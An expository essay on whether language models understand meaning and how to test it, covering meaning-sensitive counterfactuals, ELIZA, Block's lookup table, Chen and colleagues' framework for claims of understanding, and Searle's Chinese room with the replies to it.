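# Whether artificial systems can understand meaning, and how to test it

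## Responding to meaning versus imitating fluent text

Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether an artificial system can understand language. The question became practical once language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to write fluent text on almost any subject. Researchers disagree about whether these models grasp, at least in part, what words mean or only produce text that reads as if they do. An ordinary conversation rarely settles the matter, because both sides are looking at the same output.

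Suppose a user types "Anna sold a bicycle to Ben. Who has the bicycle now?" and the system correctly replies "Ben". It could have worked this out from what selling does: the seller gives the thing up and the buyer gets it. It could also have used a much simpler rule, that when a short story ends in "who has it now?" the answer is usually the last person named. Both methods produce the same reply, so telling them apart requires changing the sentence. If Anna *bought* a bicycle *from* Ben, the right answer is Anna, but the simpler rule still gives Ben.

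### Form, meaning and reference

The form of a sentence such as "Anna sold a bicycle to Ben" is the marks on the screen or the sounds in the air. Its meaning is what a competent reader gets from it, here that a bicycle changed hands for money and who sold it to whom. Reference is narrower than meaning. It is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for, such as the name "Ben" and an actual man. The sentence makes sense even if nobody called Ben exists, and "Ben" and "the buyer" can refer to the same man while meaning different things. Syntax covers the rules for arranging forms, and semantics covers what the forms mean. "Ben sold a bicycle to Anna" has the same words and syntactic pattern as the first sentence but describes the opposite transaction.

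Researchers define meaning in different ways, and their choice of definition can settle the argument early. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and communicative intent, roughly what a speaker is trying to get across, and raw text does not contain that intent. A tester can work without a theory of what meaning is by relying on competent speakers, who agree for most plain sentences on which rewordings keep the meaning and which changes alter it.

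### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the steps in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The program first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments; GPT-4's tokeniser splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can carry information about whatever "it" refers to. The numbers between input and output are the network's internal states. The final step converts them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

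The network's settings, called parameters, start out random. At each step of training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After billions of such steps the network can write fluently, but the procedure does not favour true or useful text over any other kind. Developers therefore usually train the model further. In one common method, people rank alternative replies, a separate network learns to predict their rankings, and further training adjusts the language model's parameters to favour replies that the separate network scores highly.

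Describing a system as a next-token predictor does not establish whether it can understand anything. Some critics conclude from this description alone that it cannot, an inference that Millière and Buckner call the "Redescription Fallacy". A piano can be described as a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it still produces harmony. The critics would have to show that a system of this kind is incapable of understanding. A tester with access to the network can, however, read the probabilities of "Anna" and "Ben", and can inspect or overwrite the internal states that led to them.

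### Two counterfactuals

A system's output is under meaning-sensitive control when it depends on what the input means. More precisely, the output would have changed to match if the input's meaning had changed in a relevant way, but would have stayed the same if only the wording had changed.

The bicycle sentence is enough to show both. Each sentence below comes before the question "Who has the bicycle now?"

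| Sentence | Change from the original | Right answer | Answer by the last-name rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sold a bicycle to Ben. | none | Ben | Ben |
| Anna bought a bicycle from Ben. | meaning | Anna | Ben |
| Ben bought a bicycle from Anna. | wording only | Ben | Anna |
| Ben sold a bicycle to Anna. | meaning | Anna | Anna |

In the last row, the meaning has changed, but the simple rule still gives the right answer because the cue changed with it. A variant is informative only if the meaning and the suspected cue lead to different answers. The answer should change only when the change in meaning is relevant to the question. "Anna sold a red bicycle to Ben" differs in meaning from the original, but the difference doesn't affect who has the bicycle, so the answer should stay the same. If the question were about colour, the answer should change.

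A slightly better rule would pass all four rows by answering with the last person named if the verb is "sold" and the first person named if it is "bought". It still tracks only two verbs and the order of the names, and it fails on "Anna sold a bicycle to Ben, but he gave it back". Someone could patch that too, but after enough patches the rules would start to amount to an account of how possession changes, and it is not obvious when to stop calling the result imitation. Meaning-sensitive control therefore comes in degrees, and any finding of it is relative to the range of changes the tester tried.

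The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets a similar standard for a network's internal states. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information in a way that fits its content, and the state plays a causal part in behaviour that stays stable under small disturbances. In his example, someone who steers by a map of Toronto is using what it represents, unlike someone who soaks up spilled milk with it. The counterfactuals apply the same idea to inputs and outputs.

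### ELIZA

Fluent imitation is output that reads like a competent speaker's but comes from tracking wording rather than meaning. A plain early case is the program described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), which played a psychotherapist over a typewriter terminal. The program scanned the user's sentence for keywords, favouring the highest-ranked one, then matched the sentence against one of that keyword's templates and put the pieces into a stock reply. One template turned any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", in Weizenbaum's words "independently of the meaning of BLAH".

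That template fails both counterfactuals. It responds to "I am very unhappy these days" with a sympathetic question about how long this has been going on. If "radioactive" replaces "very unhappy", it asks the same question with the new word copied in. If the original complaint is expressed without the words "I am", the template no longer matches, so the program uses another rule or an all-purpose remark.

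ELIZA could nevertheless look perceptive. Late in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types the single word "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether this has to do with the boyfriend who made the user come. The program had found no keyword and fell back on something from earlier in the conversation, but the reply reads as if a therapist were connecting two parts of a story. Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. A user who assumes the same of ELIZA's replies is supplying the understanding that the program lacks.

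### Block's lookup table

Probing exposes ELIZA's limits, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block argued that no amount of probing would be enough to establish intelligence. He began with the problem that human judges can be taken in by a program like ELIZA. Weizenbaum's own secretary had asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. This is a problem for any test with a human judge, such as the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Block therefore left the judge out and gave his opponents the best definition he could find, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

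Then he described a machine that has this capacity. Only a finite number of strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. A very large team picks out all the strings in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout, and records them on tape. The machine does nothing except look up these strings and type sentences from them. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, chooses one at random and types out the second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence from one of them.

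Such a machine would handle every variant of the bicycle question because its programmers had thought of every variant beforehand. It satisfies both counterfactuals, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason, but the argument also applies to understanding. Block makes this connection himself by comparing the machine to a person who memorises replies in Chinese but understands only English, a case close to John Searle's Chinese room.

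Block rejects the objection that, by his reasoning, the intelligence of any designed machine would belong to its designers. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, what it then worked out would be its own, whereas his table only plays back what somebody else thought of. He adds that the more basic problem is how elementary the table's processing is, so a table that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, but on Block's account that does not by itself make their output mere repetition. To judge whether it is, one has to find out how the model gets from input to output.

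If Block is right, then meaning-sensitive control, as behaviour reveals it, is evidence of understanding and cannot be all that understanding consists in.

### Why no real system is such a table

The table is also impossible to build. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a conversation of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry stored on every atom, the table would fall short by a factor of about 10³²⁰.

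Most of those strings are nonsense, so a fairer count would exclude them. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2006), uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, which gives 500 bits, or roughly 10¹⁵⁰ likely strings, for 100 words. Block considers a stricter filter, which he calls utterly arbitrary, of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words each. Five such sentences give 10⁷⁵ strings, one for every 100,000 atoms, and a sixth raises the count to 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms. The exponent depends heavily on the assumptions, but every further sentence multiplies the size of the table, and real conversations are long.

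Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, uses this growth to calculate how long a memorising machine could go undetected. He puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than 10¹²⁰ bits, generously raises that to 10²⁰⁰, and finds that about 140 words, less than a minute of talk, would be enough to expose any such machine. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the storage lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius with realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

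Block had anticipated the objection from size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so his argument needs only a logically possible machine, as Shieber grants. The two positions are compatible, and someone judging an actual product can rely on Shieber's. The models that Millière and Buckner survey have between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² parameters, far fewer than 10¹⁵⁰. A model that copes with open-ended conversation must therefore generalise, that is, produce suitable output for inputs it never stored.

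Even if a model is not a lookup table for English as a whole, it can still work as one on a particular test. Neural networks can memorise millions of arbitrary answers, and language models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word. If the bicycle question or a similar one was in the training data, the model may simply have retrieved the answer "Ben". Millière and Buckner therefore treat the lookup table as the null hypothesis, which evidence must rule out before anyone credits the model with more.

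A system can also generalise without responding to meaning. ELIZA's "I am BLAH" template is a few words long and covers an unlimited number of sentences. The last-name rule gives the correct answer for every sentence of the pattern "X sold a Y to Z", including new ones. Choi holds that a system knows a domain if a mechanism of fixed size produces correct outputs over an unbounded range of inputs. By that standard, even a system that uses only the last-name rule might count as knowing its tiny domain, which suggests that most of the disagreement is about how wide the domain has to be.

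Block also mentions a machine that the counting argument does not rule out, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with ELIZA-style tricks. A language model could be a vastly larger and subtler version of that hybrid, generalising over patterns of wording. It could instead have internal states that track who owns the bicycle. Yetman argues that representations, and not table look-up alone, drive at least some of what language models do, but he deliberately leaves open whether those representations are of features of text or of the wider world.

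Someone judging a claim of understanding can start by stating the claim, including what the system is supposed to understand. They can then choose what would count as understanding it, because some proposed conditions rule a system out before any test begins. Next, they can test how the system's behaviour responds to changes of meaning and changes of wording, using material the model is unlikely to have seen. They can then examine and alter its internal states, since behaviour alone cannot distinguish Block's machine from a speaker. Finally, they can compare the results with the claim as first stated.

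## Stating the claim before testing it

Two people can agree about everything ChatGPT does and still disagree about whether it understands English. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such disputes often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from the facts. Further testing doesn't help much in those cases, because each side judges the results by its own standard.

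To make the standard explicit, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, put every claim into the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is what it supposedly understands. Before testing the claim, someone has to specify S and T and choose a meaning for "understands". Chen and colleagues allow for several meanings and think the relevant one may depend on S and T, since understanding a programming language may be quite different from understanding a person.

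### Which system

"ChatGPT" could refer to any of the four levels that Chen and colleagues distinguish: a kind of network, one version of it, that version with web search, or the whole arrangement including the user.

| Level | What it covers | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A kind of architecture or learning method, apart from any one product | Do language models understand language? |
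| Trained system | A particular model, after training and with its parameters frozen | Does GPT-4 understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained system that can draw on tools, a knowledge source or human guidance while it runs | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it to reason step by step? |
| Distributed system | A trained system and its resources, taken as a single unit | Do GPT-4 and that person together understand logic problems? |

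The same arrangement can be described as an embedded system or a distributed system, depending on whether we attribute understanding to one part or to the whole. In the example, we could say that the model understands logic problems with a person's help, or that the pair understands them and perhaps neither does alone.

The level can greatly affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that feeds it the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar increase for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Each comparison used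 the same trained model with different harnesses, so the scores measure the model and its harness together.

Some products also route each question to one of several models, and an outsider may not know which one answered. Chen and colleagues suggest making the claim about whatever level the researcher can observe.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

To show what depends on the meaning of "understands", Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of observed distances. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a two-second fall, it predicts 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, so it can be slightly wrong where LOOK-UP's measured distance is right. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the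 answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark concludes from the scores that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time (doubling the time quadruples the distance), which the table at best implies.

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. On this account, EQUATION can understand more despite its lower score because it explicitly represents the relationship between time and distance. Defenders of the account have to specify which internal properties count and find a reliable way to detect them. Those properties also have to shape what the system does. People would hesitate to say that someone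 who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan found the law encoded in that person's brain.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do. LOOK-UP's score seems to favour it on this account, but one test covers only part of an ability. Suppose the test asked about 100 different times and LOOK-UP's table contained 83 of them, which would explain its score. On a second test using only times missing from the table, LOOK-UP would have nothing to return, while EQUATION would still calculate an answer to every question. An ability-based account can therefore also favour EQUATION if it includes performance on new cases. The same is true if it includes answering "what if things had been different?" questions, which the philosopher James Woodward regards as central to grasping how things are connected. For example, if the object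 fell on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the same formula would give 3.2 metres after two seconds, but LOOK-UP would need a new set of measurements.

Either account can add a requirement about causal history, which Chen and colleagues call etiology. The model or ability must then have arisen through the right kind of connection to its target. In their example, an image classifier's label "class 949" is about strawberries because people gave that label to photographs of strawberries when they prepared the training data. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to objects falling through air on Earth, so it might qualify as understanding those falls, though hardly gravity in general. EQUATION's history is not given, but its formula is good evidence that real measurements shaped it at some point. Applying this requirement takes facts about the programs' origins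 that the test scores do not contain.

The other possible requirement is experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she can define the word. This requirement doesn't readily separate LOOK-UP from EQUATION. Chen and colleagues also suspect that experience may be a necessary cause of some kinds of understanding without being part of them. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form an adequate internal model of it, but the understanding would still consist in the model.

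*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) combines the two core accounts. Under its definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress data from that domain. EQUATION meets both halves of this definition, since one short formula replaces a long table and covers times that nobody has measured.

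### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about whether a test score is a constitutive criterion for understanding or evidence of it. A constitutive criterion is part of what understanding is, whereas evidence only makes it more likely that understanding is present. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with the bar exam. A high score may be part of what legal understanding is, but people more commonly treat it as a sign of the knowledge, experience and ability that usually accompany it in human candidates. GPT-4 has scored within the top 10%, but it has no experience of legal practice and may lack the wider ability that such a score indicates in people. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a law graduate.

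A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and it measures performance. Its score can constitute understanding only if understanding consists in performance, as it does on an ability-based account. On a model-based account, the score is indirect evidence of something inside the system. Even people who favour an ability-based account usually mean a wider ability than answering the questions on the test, and the score is evidence for that too. LOOK-UP's 83% would be misleading evidence of a general ability to predict falls, much as a fluent conversation with Block's lookup table would mislead the person talking to it.

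Researchers often skip this step. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that they mostly report benchmark results as if the results were the capability itself. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this term from psychological testing to language models in a review of 445 benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises the results: more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly less than half reported no justification or evidence of validity.

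An earlier proposal avoided the problem by defining understanding in advance. In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson (2017) defined understanding a phenomenon as having an internal model of its causal and other relations. The more closely the model matches those relations, the better the understanding. They proposed testing whether a system can predict the phenomenon, achieve goals that involve it, explain it, and create or recreate it. For example, a system that understands the basic gates of an electronic circuit should be able to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

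All four tests measure performance, which Chen and colleagues would count as evidence of a model but not as understanding itself. Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding might pass some of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass them all. They also wrote that virtually no AI system at the time could explain things in the sense they meant. Language models now write explanations on request, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than it would have been then. Bieger and Thórisson's scheme is useful to anyone who accepts their definition, but Dr Benchmark would have no reason to accept that definition. Chen and colleagues' procedure makes choosing a definition a separate step.

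### Five steps for one claim

The procedure is to specify the system and the target, choose the notion of understanding, compare the evidence with the claim, and only then give a verdict. The claim "this language model understands who did what to whom in an English sentence" is a good worked example because it is narrow enough to test. In linguistics, the agent is the participant who acts and the patient is the one acted upon. In "The lawyer saved the author", the lawyer is the agent and the author is the patient.

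| Step | Filled in for this claim |
|---|---|
| 1. System | One trained model, identified by its exact version, working without tools or human help |
| 2. Target | Which participant is the agent and which is the patient, in single English sentences about an action between two participants |
| 3. Notion | Ability: correct answers that follow the roles when the wording changes, including in new sentences. Model: an internal state that carries the roles and that the system uses in answering. No requirement about causal history or experience |
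| 4. Evidence | For the ability, answers to questions about controlled sentences. For the model, reading and altering internal states |
| 5. Verdict | Yes, no, or a narrower claim that fits the evidence |

Anyone who thinks that words must be connected to things, or that understanding takes consciousness, can add that requirement at step 3.

A common mistake is to test one model and draw a conclusion about all of them. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied four fairly small models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They deliberately left out models with further training on human preferences, which includes most chatbots. They trained a classifier on the activity of each network's hidden units to tell whether two sentences had the same agent and patient or had them reversed. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, when guessing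 would give 50%. It would be wrong to conclude from this that language models in general barely register who did what to whom, because Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, could read a participant's role almost perfectly from the internal states of three newer models. The two teams set their classifiers different tasks, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference, but the older result clearly does not cover them.

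A model's size alone can change the result. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compared very small models at four sizes. Disabling the neurons associated with the agent role made the smaller models perform worse but the larger ones perform better.

A test can also measure something close to what it was meant to measure. Readers can work out who kicked whom in "The ball was kicked by the boy" without using grammar, because balls don't kick. Denning and colleagues therefore used reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, measured how much plausibility helps by comparing sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed" with others that have the same syntax but describe unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Three models from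 2025, answering without extended reasoning, did about equally well on both kinds when a sentence had one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and at six the average gap was over nine percentage points. If a test of these longer sentences described only plausible events, it would partly measure the model's knowledge of which events are likely.

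Word order, like the last name in the bicycle example, is a cue that can give the right answer. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, therefore treats sentences that put the patient first as the critical ones. In "The author was saved by the lawyer", for example, a model that always takes the first noun to be the agent gets the wrong answer.

Researchers have to choose a notion of understanding before they see the results, or each side can pick whichever measure suits it. Denning and colleagues' data would allow this. In all four models, the internal state for "The lawyer saved the author" was usually closer to the one for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer". Human raters instead judged the two sentences with the same meaning to be closer. Yet the classifier reached 79% accuracy when it used the weights from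 one of BERT's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry out attention. All four models fail if understanding requires roles to shape the representation of a whole sentence as strongly as they shape human judgements, but BERT arguably passes if information about roles only has to be available somewhere in the network. The standard in the table is stricter than availability, since the system also has to use the information.

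A test may produce the wrong kind of evidence for the claim. Correct answers are only indirect evidence of an internal model, and a readable internal state does not establish that the system can answer correctly. A wrong answer can also mislead. A model asked "Who is the agent?" might fail because it doesn't know the grammatical term, which is one reason Denning and colleagues studied internal states instead of asking questions. Asking "Who saved someone?" avoids that problem.

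The evidence may also cover less than the claim. In Madhusudan and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six, so "in an English sentence" would be too broad for those models. Chen and colleagues allow the tester to go back and narrow S or T. This is useful only up to a point, because LOOK-UP could master a target narrowed to the test items themselves.

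Even after researchers have narrowed a claim to test it, they can still report the result in the original, broader terms. One model's success on short sentences becomes "AI understands language", or its failure on long ones becomes "AI understands nothing". A verdict that fits the evidence is more specific, for example that this version of the model, working without tools, correctly identifies the agent and patient in new active and passive English sentences with two participants, including sentences about unlikely events. On an ability-based account, that is understanding of a narrow target, but on a model-based account, the question stays open until someone has examined the internal states.

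## Whether running a program could be enough

Some people would reject the claim about agents and patients before seeing any test results, because they think that running a program is never enough for understanding. The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980. A tester who accepts this view adds a requirement at step 3 that a language model cannot meet merely by running its program, however well it answers.

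### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His main examples were programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program should answer no, although the story doesn't say so.

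Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese. He uses the rules to match the shapes he receives with shapes to pass back, without knowing what any of them mean. He doesn't know that the papers contain a story and questions about it, or that the shapes he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He could correctly reply in Chinese that a man in the story didn't eat the hamburger, yet not know that the story mentions food. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he understands none of the story. Searle concluded that running the program isn't enough for a computer to understand the story either.

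Searle's room resembles Block's lookup table, but his argument applies to far more programs. Block's machine can only play back stored conversations, while the rules in Searle's room can be as sophisticated as anyone likes. Searle wrote that his arguments would apply equally to ELIZA and to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which includes anything a digital computer can run.

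Searle later restated the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "Derivation from Axioms":

1. Programs are purely syntactic: they operate on symbols according to form.
2. Minds have semantic contents: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself sufficient for having a mind.

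Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, give a version of the argument that replaces the premise about minds with the premise that understanding is semantic, and concludes that programs are not sufficient for understanding. In both versions, the room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not enough, because the man inside has all the syntax and apparently none of the semantics.

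### The systems reply

According to the systems reply to the Chinese room argument, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper may understand Chinese even if the man does not. The fact that he does not understand Chinese therefore fails to show that the whole system doesn't, and the premise that syntax is not enough for understanding loses its main support. Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do, usually go further and argue that running the right kind of program would be enough.

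Loginov and colleagues set out Searle's two answers. He found it hard to see how adding pieces of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. He also suggested letting the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The memorising man is a stranger case than Searle allows. If you ask him in English what happened to the hamburger, he has no idea what you mean, but if you ask him in Chinese, he gives the right answer. A defender of the systems reply can say that one head now contains two systems with hardly any access to each other's information, and that the English-speaking one cannot report on the other. Searle would say there is no second system, only a man following rules, but the dispute is about whether following those rules produces something that understands.

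Loginov and colleagues add a case in which the chemical signals between a Chinese speaker's neurons stop working, and a tiny demon runs from neuron to neuron, passing on each impulse exactly as the chemicals would have. The speaker talks and behaves as before, and presumably still understands Chinese. The demon needn't understand any Chinese, and nobody would take its ignorance as evidence that the speaker doesn't. Asking whether the man in the room understands may be a similar mistake. On Searle's behalf, they point out that the speaker with the demon still sees, moves and remembers, while the man in the room handles only paper.

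### The robot reply

That difference suggests putting the room inside a robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. People who make this reply can accept all of Searle's premises, and even his conclusion that running a program is not enough for understanding. They claim that a program with the right causal connections to the world can understand.

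Searle answers, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the man still does nothing except "follow formal instructions about manipulating formal symbols". He doesn't know that some of them come from a camera or that others move an arm. Searle also points out that anyone who makes the reply gives up strong AI, since they concede that cognition takes more than symbol manipulation.

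Loginov and colleagues think the robot is a bigger problem for Searle than this. They imagine an examiner who, before the conversation starts, puts a can of Coca-Cola in front of the man in the original room, then asks in Chinese what is in front of him. The rulebook's writers could not have known about the can, and if the answer is always "I don't know", the examiner will soon become suspicious. A camera would solve the problem, but the program would then have to link camera signals to Chinese symbols, and a man who ran the whole program for long enough might work out some of the links. When they put this to Searle in a 2015 interview, he replied that the man would receive only symbols, as a computer's processor does, and would learn nothing about what caused them.

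Searle seems to be right about the man. The robot would perform just as well if the man inside never figured anything out, so whatever he might learn doesn't explain its competence. A better response combines the robot and systems replies. The robot as a whole is connected to the can, and the man's ignorance matters no more than the demon's. Whether meaning requires such a connection is a separate question, usually called the symbol grounding problem.

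Loginov and colleagues extend their objection to the sealed room. The Chinese numerals for one, two and three consist of one, two and three strokes, so a man asked to continue the series could guess that the next symbol means four. An examiner could ask how long the conversation has lasted, and no rulebook can contain the answer in advance. The examiner could also propose a game, such as answering only yes or no, from which the man might gradually learn which symbol means yes. Searle can allow such exchanges and risk the man learning some Chinese, or forbid them and have a room that no longer passes an unrestricted Turing test. Loginov and colleagues conclude only that Searle has not shown that the right program wouldn't understand.

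Part of this objection depends on how the input reaches the man. If it arrived as numbers, as text does in a language model, he would see no strokes to count, and a clock could supply the time as another number. The conversation could then cover numerals and time without giving him those clues. The games are a harder case, because any such encoding preserves patterns of use. Still, the argument requires only that a man could run the program and learn nothing from it.

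### The brain-simulator reply and biological naturalism

Suppose instead that the program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the story and answers the questions. If she understands the story, it seems odd to deny that the simulation does. Accepting this reply means rejecting the premise that syntax is not enough for understanding, at least for programs that copy a brain's organisation in this much detail.

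Searle replied by replacing the rulebook with water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse (a junction between neurons) in the speaker's brain. The man follows instructions to turn valves on and off until the right answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, because the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the neurons' firings, not what those firings cause in a brain.

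This example may be persuasive partly because plumbing is slow and clumsy. Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes a similar point about another of Block's thought experiments, in which the population of China simulates a brain by two-way radio. If a silicon chip did the same thing in nanoseconds, the logic would be the same, but people's intuitions would often change. Loginov and colleagues imagine a planet whose inhabitants simulate David Hume's brain as he drinks claret and thinks about induction. Each inhabitant acts at most once a day, so a few seconds of Hume's thinking takes years. It is hard to believe that the simulated Hume tastes the wine. Loginov and colleagues think the idea becomes less absurd if the planet also talks to us, very slowly, and answers objections to Hume's theory.

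David Chalmers objects instead to the premise that programs are purely syntactic. He argues that a program on paper is purely formal, but running it on a computer is a physical process with causes and effects, so what is true of the written program may not be true of the running one. Loginov and colleagues answer that the man in Searle's thought experiment is carrying out the program, so the experiment already concerns a running program.

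Searle's position, called biological naturalism, is that brains produce minds through their causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. This includes producing intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about a hamburger. Searle thinks a machine could have intentionality too, but that the right program would not be enough, because the machine "would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain". He sees no reason to expect a simulation of thought to think, since a simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything.

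Kim objects that Searle says where the power is found but not what it is. It might be the brain's ability to track the structure of the world, in which case computers could have it too. It might be the production of conscious experience, in which case the argument is really about consciousness. Or it might be a combination, in which case Searle has given one name to several separable things. Kim quotes the philosopher Emma Borg, who similarly suspects that original intentionality is "unlikely to be a single, homogeneous capacity".

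### What a test could show if Searle is right

Searle stipulates that the room passes every conversational test, including every variant of the bicycle question. On his view, a system could show perfect meaning-sensitive control over every sentence anyone tried and still understand nothing. A behavioural test could still count against a claim of understanding if the system failed it, but no result could establish the claim.

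Looking inside the machine doesn't help much either. It would expose Block's table of stored answers, but Searle's argument also applies to any method of working out the answers. If a tester found an internal state that tracked who owned the bicycle, Searle could reply that the man in the room could calculate the same state with a pencil. Searle would want evidence that the machine has the same relevant causal powers as a brain, but he didn't specify those powers, so nobody knows what to measure.

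Someone who accepts Searle's argument can still use the tests. They can measure whether a model correctly identifies agents and patients in new sentences. Searle had no reason to deny that a program could have this ability, though he would deny that the ability constitutes understanding.

### From written rules to learned weights

Training, not a programmer, sets a language model's parameters, also called weights, and the result is nothing like a book of instructions about Chinese characters. The formal argument still applies, because training and running a network are both arithmetic, which the man in the Chinese room could do by hand. A trained network with 10¹⁰ parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. At one operation a second, a single token would take him about 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 600 years, and he would be no closer to understanding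 Chinese at the end.

In a 1990 article for *Scientific American*, Searle imagined a gymnasium full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in a network. Nobody in the gym learns any Chinese. Someone who accepts the systems reply will say that the gym as a whole understands Chinese, just as they say of the room.

Other writers think learned networks do make a difference. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay by the journalist Robert Wright, in effect denies that Searle's statement that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics" holds for trained language models. Wright asks the reader to plot animals on a graph, with deadliness on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so the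 distances reflect something about the animals. A language model builds a map like this during training, with thousands of dimensions, and uses it to produce its answers. Wright pictures the man's rulebook as containing no such map.

Searle could reply that the coordinates are still only numbers, and that they are about tigers only for people who know what the axes mean. Wright anticipates this and points to models that also process images, so that a user can aim a phone at an apple and ask what it is. But this is the robot reply with a phone in place of the television camera, and Searle would answer it the same way. The real disagreement is about the definition of understanding. Wright proposes that understanding means using structures of information processing that work like those critical to understanding in the human brain. Under that definition, a map of meanings is relevant evidence,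 even though a man could calculate it without understanding it.

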